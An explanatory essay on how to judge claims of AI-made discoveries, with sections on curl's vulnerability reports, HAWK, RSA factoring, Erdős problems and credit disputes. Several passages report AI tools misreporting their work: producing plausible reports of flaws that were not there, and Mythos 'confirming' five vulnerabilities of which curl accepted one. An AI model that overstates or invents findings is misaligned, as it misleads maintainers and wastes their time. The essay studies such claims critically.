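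Some apparent binders may be errors. If the test never missed a true binder and wrongly accepted 1% of the others, about 8% of the reported binders would be false. If it wrongly accepted 5%, about 43% would be false. These error rates are hypothetical, but they show why biologists confirm a binder with a second method that works on a different principle.

A true binder may also bind too weakly to be of use. When a protein is plentiful, the fraction of target molecules that it occupies is

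$$\text{fraction bound} = \frac{C}{C + K_d}$$

where *C* is the protein's concentration and *K*₍d₎, the dissociation constant, is the concentration at which half the targets are occupied. A protein with a dissociation constant of one micromolar occupies half of its targets in a test at that concentration. At a hundredth of the concentration, which may be all that a patient's tissue receives, it occupies only 1%.

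A binding test doesn't show whether the protein also binds to any of the thousands of other molecules in a cell, or whether attaching to the target changes what the target does. A protein can bind to a virus without stopping it from infecting anything. Researchers need cell tests to check these things, then animal studies and clinical trials to learn whether the protein is safe and helps patients. Most candidate drugs fail at some stage of this testing. OpenAI's result falls between "made" and "useful". A similar case is the CRISPR-like enzyme system that Anthropic announced in September 2026, whose function was still unknown a month later.

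### A report of discoveries that nobody could check

Sometimes the report itself is unreliable. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, released a paper about an AI tool at a large American company. He wrote that the company had introduced the tool in stages to about a thousand materials scientists, and that those who had it discovered 44% more materials. Prominent economists praised the work. Al Majalla's *AI models are dreaming up the materials of the future* used it to argue that AI-designed batteries and superconductors were "no pipe-dream".

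In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. The university gave no details, citing student privacy.

Readers could not have found the problem by checking the discoveries, because the paper did not name the company or list the compounds. In this respect it was a weaker source than the A-Lab paper, whose diffraction patterns let outsiders find its mistakes within weeks. The 44% figure was also very precise for a claim that rested entirely on one person's account of private data.

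A reader who had believed the paper would also have become more confident in other claims about AI and materials. Once the data lost their credibility, that reader should have returned to their earlier level of confidence. Becoming more sceptical than before would have been another mistake, since an unreliable report that AI speeds up discovery is not evidence that it doesn't.

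## Checking a reported security flaw

People can usually check a reported security flaw faster than they can check a new material, because anyone with the software can run it. Deciding whether the flaw would help an attacker is harder, and in 2026 people using AI began to report flaws faster than some developers could make that decision.

### What a vulnerability report claims

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the software should prevent. A report of one makes three claims:

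- The flaw exists. The best evidence is a reproducer, a short program or script that triggers the faulty behaviour. Someone other than the reporter should run it on the current version.
- An attacker can reach it. The software's maintainers usually settle this, because they know which behaviour is intended and how people use the program.
- The damage is as severe as stated. This depends on what an attacker would gain and how many conditions would have to hold at once.

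The most detailed public record of such reports comes from curl, a free program for transferring data that has perhaps 30 billion installations. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, regularly publishes figures on the reports the project receives. *A CVE dispute* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a reported bug that was real but didn't qualify as a vulnerability. Curl fixed the bug, but only someone who already had privileges on the victim's computer could have exploited it. The reporter appealed to MITRE, which oversees the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, known as CVEs. In June 2026 MITRE agreed with curl that the bug didn't belong in the catalogue.

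If a reproducer triggers a flaw before a fix but not afterwards, the fix is good evidence that the flaw existed. It is still weak evidence of a vulnerability, because developers fix harmless bugs too. In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg (2026) estimates that AI tools led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over eight to ten months, and that perhaps a dozen of the findings became CVEs. At that rate, a company that counted every fix as a security flaw would overstate its total about twentyfold.

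### From slop to "high-quality chaos"

In July 2025 Stenberg wrote that about a fifth of that year's reports to curl were "AI slop", plausible text about problems that weren't there. Only about one report in 20 described a real vulnerability. Stenberg (2025) told the project's mailing list, in *Daniel's week* for December 20, that curl had received 12 reports in one week through HackerOne, a website for reporting flaws, and confirmed none of them. He added that a stream of good reports had also arrived that week, some by email.

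Curl paid more than $90,000 for valid reports over seven years, according to the security company AISLE. It ended the payments at the end of January 2026 because of AI slop. Yet AI had also been finding real flaws in curl. AISLE counts 24 accepted code changes and five CVEs from its own AI system in the months before the payments stopped. By January, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. "Written with AI" was therefore a poor reference class even then, since it combined people who had checked the AI's findings with people who hadn't.

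The share of reports that described real vulnerabilities rose within months, reaching about 15% or 16% by April, although nearly all the reports showed signs of AI use (daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* summarizes Stenberg's post). When someone asked Stenberg what curl had done to improve the reports, he replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed" (bagder (2026), his social network account). A developer who still assumed that only 5% of reports were real would have underestimated the share by a factor of three.

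The reasons for rejecting reports changed too. In one week of April, curl received seven reports and confirmed one. Stenberg (2026) explained in *Daniel's week* for April 11 that recently rejected reports tended to describe ordinary bugs or unclear documentation. The AI tools had become much better at the first of the three claims than at the second and third.

### The same sentence from different people

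Suppose a maintainer receives a report that reads, "This bug lets a malicious server take over the user's computer." The wording is almost no evidence that the claim is true, so the maintainer has to judge it by the sender's record and by what is attached to the report.

The table uses curl's rates for strangers in 2025 and in spring 2026, along with a hypothetical researcher whose reports hold up 60% of the time. For illustration, it assumes that 80% of real reports and 10% of false ones include a reproducer that works when a maintainer runs it. A working reproducer therefore has a likelihood ratio of 8, and the lack of one has a ratio of 2/9.

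| Sender | Prior | Without a working reproducer | With one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger in 2025 | 5% | 1% | 30% |
| A stranger in spring 2026 | 15% | 4% | 59% |
| A researcher with a good record | 60% | 25% | 92% |

The same claim of a security flaw can deserve 1% or 92% confidence. A stranger who supplies a working reproducer deserves more belief than a respected researcher who doesn't, at least at the 2026 rate.

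Reproducers lose much of this value once AI tools attach one to nearly every report. If every real report and 90% of false ones included a working reproducer, reproducers would be only 1.1 times as common among real reports as among false ones. Seeing one would then raise the chance that a stranger's report is real from 15% to just 16%. Most of the false reports would describe real behaviour that doesn't threaten anyone.

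### What the stronger systems found

Google announced in August 2025 that its Big Sleep agent had found 20 flaws in open-source programs, including the media tools FFmpeg and ImageMagick. It said the agent had found and reproduced each flaw without human help, and that an expert had reviewed each one before Google reported it. Google didn't say how many findings its experts had rejected, so outsiders couldn't work out how often the agent was wrong.

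The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, was better suited to measuring this. For its final, also in August 2025, the organisers planted flaws in real open-source code, so they could count how many the competing systems missed. The systems found 54 of the planted flaws, more than three-quarters of the total, and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so the success rate might not carry over to other software.

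Anthropic made a much larger claim in April 2026, that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser (cryptonewz's *Anthropic's Mythos AI could have major implications for DeFi* (2026) reprints CoinDesk's story). Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre thought the model appeared to be a significant change but noted that nobody could test it independently, because only a restricted group of companies had access.

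The curl project gave outsiders one way to check. In May someone with access ran Mythos on curl's code and sent Stenberg the results, which listed five vulnerabilities that the AI itself had "confirmed". Curl's security team spent some hours reviewing them and agreed with one, which it rated low severity. Three others were behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and the last was an ordinary bug.

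A larger test followed when curl joined Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that looks for flaws in important open-source programs. Anthropic doesn't seem to say which model the service uses. On November 5 the scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, each with a reproducer. According to Stenberg in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs, and one report had the problem backwards, so its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described.

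| System | Claimed | Confirmed as vulnerabilities | Patched | Who confirmed them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep, August 2025 | 20 | 20, before reporting | Not stated at the time | Google's own experts |
| AI Cyber Challenge final | Not comparable | 54 planted and 18 real | 43 of the planted ones | The organisers, for planted flaws |
| Mythos on curl, May 2026 | 5 | 1 | 1 | Curl's security team |
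| OSS Scanner on curl, November 2026 | 45 | 5 | 30 of 41 real bugs, within weeks | Curl's maintainers |

The OSS Scanner's reports to curl identified a real problem in the code 91% of the time and a real vulnerability 11% of the time. Someone reading a headline about security flaws should look at the 11% figure, though the 91% figure is more relevant to someone who wants to fix bugs. Some of the gap exists because curl had recently become stricter about what it counts as a low-severity vulnerability. But the rate of ordinary bugs was also far above the 43% that curl had seen in other reports that year.

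We can't infer from these rates how many of the thousands of flaws Mythos reported were real. Developers have examined curl more closely than most programs, so the flaws that were easy to find had probably already been fixed. Anthropic may also have checked its headline findings more carefully than the results of a single scan for a volunteer project.

After the May scan, Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been "primarily marketing", though he said he could speak only for one program. Later events made that look too dismissive of Anthropic's tools. On September 15, an Anthropic researcher using the OSS Scanner reported a flaw in curl that the security team confirmed within hours (Stenberg, *Scrutinize our assessments*). It was only the third flaw since 2021 that curl had rated as high in severity, and curl brought its next release forward because of it (Stenberg, 2026,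 *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). A success rate of 11% doesn't capture the value of a finding like that.

The May scan was also weak evidence that curl was nearly free of flaws. In June the curl project fixed 18 vulnerabilities in one release, including one that was 25 years old (SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*). If all 18 were already in the code that Mythos scanned, Mythos had found about 6% of them. By November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. A scan that finds nothing is good evidence of safety only if it would probably have found a flaw had there been one.

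### The cost of checking

Anyone can now produce a detailed report in minutes, but maintainers still need hours to check it. In July 2025 Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, wrote that a report typically took three or four people half an hour to three hours each. If one report in 20 was real, curl spent roughly 30 to 240 person-hours checking reports for every vulnerability it confirmed.

Better reports reduce the checking time per confirmed vulnerability but can still leave maintainers with more work. The share of curl's reports that were real tripled in 2026, which should have cut that time by two-thirds. But curl also received twice as many reports as in 2025, so the total checking time would have doubled. There would also have been about six times as many real vulnerabilities, each needing a patch, a test and a public advisory. By late May curl was getting more than one report a day,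 and Stenberg was spending almost all his time on them.

A backlog also delays the most serious reports. A team that receives eight reports a week and can check six will have about 50 waiting after six months. If it checks them in the order they arrive, a report of a severe flaw that comes in then will wait about two months.

Curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports in July 2026. Stenberg called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while, and no emergency arose, though he said he didn't yet know whether attackers had benefited. He also belonged to other projects' security teams, which saw no real slowdown that month, so the pause gave curl's maintainers a rest but didn't solve the problem.

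Most projects would rather filter reports than refuse them. Curl first tried requiring reporters to declare whether they had used AI. According to LWN, this worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Banning offenders failed because they could open new accounts, and public shaming helped only a little.

The effect of ending the payments is harder to judge. Reports improved soon afterwards, but Stenberg credits the better tools, and the number of reports went up. Curl also moved its reporting to GitHub at the same time, then returned to HackerOne a month later. *curl security moves again* (Stenberg, 2026) calls the move to GitHub a mistake. Because these changes overlapped, nobody can say how much slop ending the payments prevented.

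Better evidence supports requiring a reproducer. In the November batch, 41 of the 45 findings were at least real bugs, which suggests that the requirement removes most invented flaws, but it doesn't remove trivial ones. Stenberg also asks reporters to begin with a few human-written sentences explaining the flaw and the harm it does. Someone who can't write them probably doesn't understand the finding well enough to report it.

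A refundable deposit would make reporters pay for false reports. If a project pays a reward *R* for a real flaw and keeps a deposit *D* when the report is false, a reporter who thinks the flaw is real with probability *q* expects to gain only if

$$q > \frac{D}{R + D}$$

With a $500 reward and a $50 deposit, a reporter expects to gain only if *q*, the probability that the report is right, is above 9%. That would discourage people who send in guesses they know are right one time in 20. It wouldn't discourage someone whom a chatbot has convinced, because that person thinks *q* is close to 1. If a project pays no reward, as is now the case with curl, a deposit would mostly be charging volunteers for helping. Stenberg considered a fee in 2025 but thought it hostile for an open project, so there is no evidence from curl on how well one would work.

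A sender's reputation helps a maintainer decide which reports to read first, as the table of senders suggests. But most of curl's reports come from first-time senders, and a rule that accepted only known researchers would exclude nearly all of them, including some with real findings.

AI triage, in which a model reads the reports first, could save the most time. Suppose that 15 of 100 reports are real, and the model rejects 90% of the false ones and 10% of the real ones. Maintainers would have about 22 left to read, 61% of them real, but they would never see one or two real vulnerabilities. That may be acceptable for minor flaws but is dangerous for severe ones. The slides for Stenberg (2026), *Open Source Security in spite of AI*, list AI analyzers that dismiss valid reports among the problems AI has caused. A triage model may also overlook the same things as the model that wrote the report.

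Since October 26, curl has sorted reports by severity. Reporters submit minor flaws in public, where anyone can help assess them, and only serious ones stay private. Over 90% of recent reports could quickly be classed as minor. Attackers can also read about minor flaws earlier, but the policy seems sensible because maintainers have little time for private review and can spend it on the few reports where a mistake would do serious harm.

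### HAWK

HAWK was a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message. An international team that included researchers at Leiden University had designed it to withstand quantum computers (Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026)). NIST was considering it as a US standard, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. On July 28, 2026, Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that Mythos had found a much better attack on it. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs, and involved one researcher who wasn't a specialist in this kind of cryptography. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the announcement.

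HAWK's security depends on the difficulty of a certain problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two researchers had already proved that finding an extra symmetry in the lattice would roughly halve the dimension an attacker had to deal with. Mythos found such a symmetry, and the expected work to recover a key for HAWK-256, a small version meant as a challenge for attackers, fell from 2^64 to 2^38 steps, a factor of about 67 million.

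The phrase "half the key strength" is easy to misread. HAWK's team confirmed that the attack roughly halves the size of the hardest calculation an attacker must do, but that doesn't halve the exponent in the estimate of the work required. For HAWK-512, a version meant for real use, the estimate fell from 2^150 to 2^108, according to The Hacker News (2026). This is over four trillion times less work, but still far more than anyone could carry out.

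Experts could judge the claim quickly because the attack is easy to test. The full attack on HAWK-256 takes about four hours on a large server. Anyone can generate a new key, let the program try to recover it, and check whether the result can sign a message that NIST's software accepts. A faulty method would almost certainly fail this test, so a single success is very strong evidence that the attack works. Experts also knew from the earlier theorem exactly what the symmetry would do if it existed.

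Anthropic had sent the designers the attack in June, so they had weeks to examine it before the announcement. That time mattered for the full-size versions because nobody can run the attack on them, so experts have to check the analysis instead. The designers' confirmation was especially believable because it ended their own scheme's chances. They said doubling the parameters would restore its security but make it too inefficient to compete.

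The flaw was fatal to HAWK, but it did not put the public at risk because nobody was using the scheme to protect anything. An announcement about "broken encryption" could easily lead readers to think that it did.

Surviving two years of review was weaker evidence of the scheme's security than it seemed. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), written the day after the announcement, the cryptographer Matthew Green pointed out that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of known tools. If a new scheme has a 20% chance of a serious flaw and reviewers would find half of such flaws, surviving review lowers the chance only to about 11%. SIKE, another NIST candidate, had also failed late, when researchers broke it in an hour on a laptop.

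Anthropic's second result that day was much harder to check. Mythos had improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data, with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. Anthropic estimated that the new attack was 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones. Nobody can run it, because it would still need more encrypted messages than anyone could ever collect, so Anthropic measured parts of the attack and calculated the rest. Mythos took about a week to find the method, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was right. Green thought it was unclear how real the speed-up was. He described verification as the new bottleneck, because models are better at producing convincing results than real ones.

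### RSA-260 and RSA-896

Factoring records are even easier to check, because a reader needs neither the attacker's program nor an expert. On September 3, 2026, Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number and wrote that it divides RSA-260, a challenge number of 260 digits, or 862 bits (Cook 2026, *New RSA number factored*). Anyone could confirm the claim by dividing RSA-260 by the number he posted.

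Lu gave almost no details of the method beyond a remark about paper and pencil that was probably a joke. No AI seems to have been involved, though Cognition's own AI gave conflicting accounts (Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*). None of this cast doubt on the factors.

Sixteen days later Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, factored the larger RSA-896 with Claude's help. Weis (2026) prints the number and both factors in *RSA-896*. A reader can check the last three digits by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, and 919 × 489 = 449,391, so their product must end in 391, as RSA-896 does. About one in 400 wrong pairs would pass this test, if neither factor was even or ended in 5. A computer can multiply the full numbers in an instant, which would expose any wrong pair.

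We can be certain that the two numbers are the factors, but this doesn't show that the encryption people use is in danger. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics chips, and that the calculation took ten days and about 30 years of combined chip time. RSA keys in real use usually have at least 2,048 bits, and the difficulty rises steeply with length. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) still puts such keys out of reach of ordinary computers.

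### Flaws that outsiders cannot examine

In November 2026, rumours spread for two weeks that an AI had secretly broken widely used encryption, and some people on social media falsely claimed that RSA had been broken. Anthropic then released four papers about lattice cryptography. One described a new quantum attack on problems that two of NIST's new standards rely on (Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*).

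In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), outside cryptographers who had seen the results two weeks earlier judged that the new attack needs vastly more computation against the actual standards than the best older attacks, which are already impractical. The new attack still matters because it would compare better with the older ones if the standards' keys were much larger, and because researchers may improve it. There was an important result, as rumoured, but its severity had been greatly exaggerated.

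A few days later, on December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government but gave no technical details, so the public couldn't check the claim. They said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's new standards. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat to the public'*, took this as a strong sign that no cryptographic disaster was imminent.

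The weaknesses probably exist. Two rival companies say they found them independently, and the government cited the discoveries when it urged a faster move to the new standards. Both companies have also moved the change to their own systems up from several years away to the first half of 2027, which would be an expensive step to take if there were no flaw. The severity is much less certain, because outsiders have only the companies' word that there is no immediate threat, and the companies consulted closely with the government on what to disclose.

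It is sometimes possible to prove a discovery without revealing the method. Lu proved that he had factored RSA-260 without explaining how, and a company with a practical attack could likewise prove it by solving a public challenge. If the weaknesses make an attack easier but still impractical, no such demonstration is possible, and outside experts will have to read the mathematics.

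## Finding out whether the result is new and whether the AI produced it

Eric Lu's factors of RSA-260 are certainly correct, but nobody can tell from them how he found them. Many results credited to AI don't show how they were found either. Even if such a result is correct, the AI didn't discover it if someone had already published it, if the answer was in the system's training data or prompt, or if a person supplied the main idea.

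### Checking where an answer came from

Each of these possibilities needs its own check, and each check can miss something.

| What may have happened | How to check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Someone had already published the result | Search the literature and ask specialists | Old papers, papers in other languages, and the same result in different terms |
| The answer was in the training data | Compare the answer's date with the training cut-off (the date of the newest training data), and search the data | Paraphrases, and data added in later stages of training |
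| The answer, or a strong hint, was in the prompt or in files the system could read | Read the complete logs, including every web page and file the system opened | Hints from earlier sessions that the logs leave out |
| A person supplied the main idea | Read the logs, ask everyone involved what they did, and rerun the system without the idea | Ideas that people had discussed elsewhere |

Anyone can search the literature, but a search that finds nothing is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose that a share *r* of correct answers are already in the literature, and that a search finds such an answer with probability *s*. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the answer is old anyway is

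$$\frac{r(1-s)}{r(1-s) + (1-r)}$$

In Google DeepMind's run on the Erdős problems, 13 answers were correct and addressed the intended question. Nine of them were old, so *r* was about 69%. If a search finds 80% of old answers, one search that found nothing would leave a 31% chance that the answer is old. A second, independent search that also found nothing would lower this to 8%. Searches often fail because earlier authors described the same thing differently, as happened with MatterGen's tantalum–chromium oxide.

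Usually only the developer can search the training data and the logs. It can also run the system again without the suspected hint, which is the most direct test of whether the system needed it. If the answer has since been published, the rerun has to use a saved copy of the model whose training ended before publication, without web access. Success is strong evidence that the system can find the answer alone, but failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because a system that can solve a problem may still fail on most attempts.

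### The Erdős claim of October 2025 and what followed

OpenAI's claim about ten Erdős problems began with accurate posts. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at the company, wrote that GPT-5 had found that someone solved problem 339 about 20 years earlier, though Thomas Bloom's site listed it as open. Mark Sellke then reported that he and a colleague had used thousands of queries to find solutions to ten problems the site listed as open, including 339. Kevin Weil left out the literature search when he repeated the news, writing that GPT-5 had solved ten problems and made progress on 11 others, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*.

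On Bloom's site, "open" meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution. He had started the list in 2023 for his own use, and by August 2025 it had nearly 1,000 problems, more than one person could keep track of. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that 111 problems changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, and that some of them had been solved years earlier. Anyone who knew this history would have expected a good search to find more old solutions.

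After Bloom objected, OpenAI's researchers deleted or revised their posts and acknowledged that the model had found existing papers. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the episode embarrassing, and Yann LeCun of Meta mocked it. Both worked for OpenAI's competitors, so their scorn was weak evidence. Bloom's correction was much stronger evidence because anyone could look up the papers. Like Bloom, Terence Tao and other mathematicians thought the episode showed that AI could help with difficult literature searches.

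Two amateurs soon made the same mistake. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, now an undergraduate at Cambridge, posted a proof of Erdős problem 333 that he and his friend Liam Price had obtained from an AI model. He wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, it was the first time a language model had autonomously solved an Erdős problem that no human had solved. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake, said it was his second of this kind, and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

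Ten days later the pair got a solution to problem 728 from GPT-5.2 Pro, and this time nobody could find an earlier one. They had noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when told that a problem was unsolved, so their prompts hinted that this one was easier than it was. The hint affected how the model searched but supplied no mathematics, so the solution still counts as the model's.

The evidence of novelty is far better for the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about the problem. OpenAI noted that the best known lower bound had hardly changed since 1946. Many specialists had studied the problem, and most of them believed the conjecture was true. They would very probably have known of an earlier solution. Nine leading mathematicians examined the proof and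 wrote about it. Within days, other people used related techniques to solve other important problems, which they would probably have done earlier if the idea had been familiar.

### How a possible leak weakens evidence of ability

Suppose a reader wants to know whether a system can solve a certain kind of hard problem without help. For illustration, a capable system solves half of such problems and an incapable one solves 1%, so a success has a likelihood ratio of 50 in favour of capability. But if the answer was available to the system, a capable and an incapable system might both succeed 90% of the time. If ℓ is the probability that the answer was available, the ratio becomes

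$$\frac{0.9\,\ell + 0.5\,(1-\ell)}{0.9\,\ell + 0.01\,(1-\ell)}$$

The table shows how quickly the evidence weakens, for a reader who began with a 20% probability that the system was capable.

| Probability that the answer was available | Likelihood ratio of a success | Probability that the system is capable |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 93% |
| 1% | 27 | 87% |
| 10% | 5.5 | 58% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 28% |
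| 90% | 1.1 | 21% |

Even a one-in-ten chance that the answer leaked to the system removes most of the evidence that the system worked it out. Checking the answer again doesn't restore that evidence, because a leaked answer would be just as correct.

A success also raises the probability that the answer had leaked, from 10% to 48% in the 10% row. That probability would be 91% for a reader who was sure that the system couldn't solve such problems alone, but only 17% for one who was sure that it could. A strong record on problems where no leak was possible should therefore make a system's other successes less suspicious.

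### Google's AI co-scientist

In February 2025 Google announced its AI co-scientist, a set of AI agents that propose and rank scientific hypotheses. One test used a question from José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London. His team studied pieces of bacterial DNA that spread by packing themselves into protein shells. The shells need tails to enter a new cell, and the DNA takes these tails from viruses that infect bacteria. Nobody had understood how the same pieces of DNA reached so many species. After years of work, the team had found that the shells could use tails from viruses of different species, and that each kind of tail let them enter different bacteria. The team had not yet published this.

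Two days after Penadés asked the system the question, it returned five hypotheses, and the first was his team's answer. He told the BBC that he had emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, and that Google said it did not. He also said that the other four hypotheses made sense and that his team was now working on one it had never considered. In their paper on the system, Google's researchers called the result a "parallel in silico discovery", meaning one made by computer alongside the laboratory work.

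Michael Le Page reported in New Scientist the following month that the system had been given a 2023 paper by Penadés's team. That paper's title already stated that the DNA "steals bacteriophage tails". Penadés told him that all the pieces had been published separately and that the system had put them together. When the team published the 2023 paper, they thought the DNA could take tails only from viruses in the same cell. The system may have found the answer partly because it overlooked this supposed limit.

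These two accounts are compatible. The full hypothesis was unpublished, and nothing suggests that the system had seen it, but its inputs included most of what it needed. The team already knew the result, so it wasn't new, and the test was of the system's ability. How much the test shows depends on how hard the last step was. Google could measure this by giving the same question and the same paper to biologists who don't know the answer. If 40% of them included it among their five best guesses, even a perfect assistant would be only 2.5 times as likely to succeed as an ordinary biologist. If 1% did, this likelihood ratio could be as high as 100.

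The hypothesis the team had never considered would be a better test of whether the AI produced the idea, because nobody could have leaked it or hinted at it. Its value depends on whether experiments confirm it.

### Anthropic's CRISPR-like system

Anthropic's announcement in September 2026 led to a sharper dispute. The company said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists use to edit genes. Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. According to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Rodríguez Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the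 search more than Anthropic suggested.

According to the New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic said that it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not read them. If both statements are true, they rule out the two most obvious ways the result could have been copied. A biologist could still have told the agents where to look, based on a conference, a published paper or their own judgement.

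If Mestre is right that the findings are the same, Anthropic's result was not new, even if Claude found it without help. Whether Claude found it alone is a separate question, and three kinds of evidence would help to settle it:

- The full prompts and logs would show whether people directed the agents to a particular family of enzymes, and whether they did so before or after the agents had found anything.
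- The Copenhagen team's conversations would show which findings it shared and when. Anthropic could then check whether the model's training had ended before that date. If not, it could search the training data for the exact protein sequences, which are long enough that a match would hardly be a coincidence.
- A rerun with an older copy of the model and a general instruction would show whether agents find the system without guidance.

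Matches in details that the two groups had no scientific reason to have in common would also help show whether one copied the other. If the enzyme system is real, any two careful searches of the same databases might find it, so the fact that both groups found it is weak evidence of copying. Agreement on an arbitrary choice or a mistake, such as the same wrong starting point for a gene, would be much stronger evidence. If independent groups would share such a mistake 1% of the time, and a copier would repeat it half the time, the shared mistake would give a likelihood ratio of 50 in favour of copying.

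Suppose a reader gives guidance a 50% probability, independent rediscovery 40% and copying 10%, and a general rerun then finds the same system. If a rerun would find it 60% of the time when Claude had found it alone, and 10% of the time otherwise, the probability of rediscovery would rise to 80% and that of copying would fall to about 3%.

### OpenAI's ten results and the missing citations

Mathematicians have had similar disputes about results whose correctness nobody seriously questions. Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean code for OpenAI's ten results of August 2026 contained no unproved steps. The complaints that followed were about whose ideas the proofs used.

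One of the ten results gives a better upper limit on how densely spheres can fill a space with very many dimensions. Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, said the proof depended on an argument from a 2016 paper he wrote with a collaborator, and that OpenAI's paper presented that argument as its own. He called this deliberate and said it pointed to research misconduct (Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*).

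Another result is the first example of a group that isn't *sofic*, meaning that simpler, finite groups can't approximate it in a certain way. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge was stunned until he read the proof closely. He and some colleagues found that its main step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit these ideas in the paper, and he blamed the company's publicity. OpenAI had announced that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade", but later reworded this. A spokesperson said the company was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper.

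Anyone can check Miller's main complaint by comparing the two papers. But a missing citation doesn't show that the omission was deliberate, and Fournier-Facio's account of the other proof suggests a less sinister explanation. The theorems can be new even though important parts of the arguments are not. "Solved by combining recent ideas" is a more modest and more accurate description here than "solved after a decade without progress".

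Missing citations mean something different when an AI found the argument. A Slashdot comment quotes an unnamed mathematician as saying that when a human leaves out closely related work, colleagues assume the person didn't know about it. That assumption isn't justified for a language model, which may well have learned from the work in training. The people who wrote up OpenAI's results could have searched for earlier uses of each main argument as well as earlier proofs of each theorem.

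Andreas Thom of TU Dresden, a co-author of the 2019 paper, and a colleague had spent months discussing extensions of his work with ChatGPT. Thom asked OpenAI whether those conversations had been in the training data, and whether the model could access them while it worked on the proof. Outsiders can't check either possibility. Sellke replied in one line that this had not happened. Thom later called the answer dishonest, because he thought it could only have addressed the second question (Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026)). He did not claim to have proof that OpenAI had used his conversations, and he asked the company to explain the basis for its denial.

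Thom had switched off training on his conversations on June 29, but OpenAI could still have trained on earlier ones. Its rules for individual accounts let it train on their content unless the user opts out, and it says that opting out covers only new conversations. Thom also found it suspicious that the model had used his approach when most researchers preferred another. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because his approach was already in print and readers see only the attempt that succeeded. If his approach was the one that works, a successful proof would probably have used it even if the model had never seen his conversations. Records of which data went into the model would be much better evidence than the similarity of the ideas.

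### The Navier–Stokes announcement

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a Navier–Stokes proof that its agents had found. The proof settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, by showing that a fluid's speed can become infinite even when the outside force is smooth. Lean had confirmed the theorem, so the dispute that followed was about credit.

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working with Levent Alpöge on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Alpöge worked at Anthropic, but Buckmaster said that the collaboration was a personal one. They used models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. The main dates are not in dispute:

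- By August 22 the pair had a Lean-checked proof that solutions of the Euler equations can break down when a smooth force acts on the fluid.
- On September 1 OpenAI heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and set its new model to work on all the open ones.
- On September 5 its agents found the Navier–Stokes proof. OpenAI finished checking it in Lean the next day and contacted the pair.
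- Just before midnight on September 7 Buckmaster published the pair's results and his account of the affair. OpenAI's announcement came about 12 hours later.

Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress and then adopted the same method (Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*). He said the two had put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and that he got no answer when he asked whether the model had been trained on those drafts. But he wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data, and that he was not accusing anyone.

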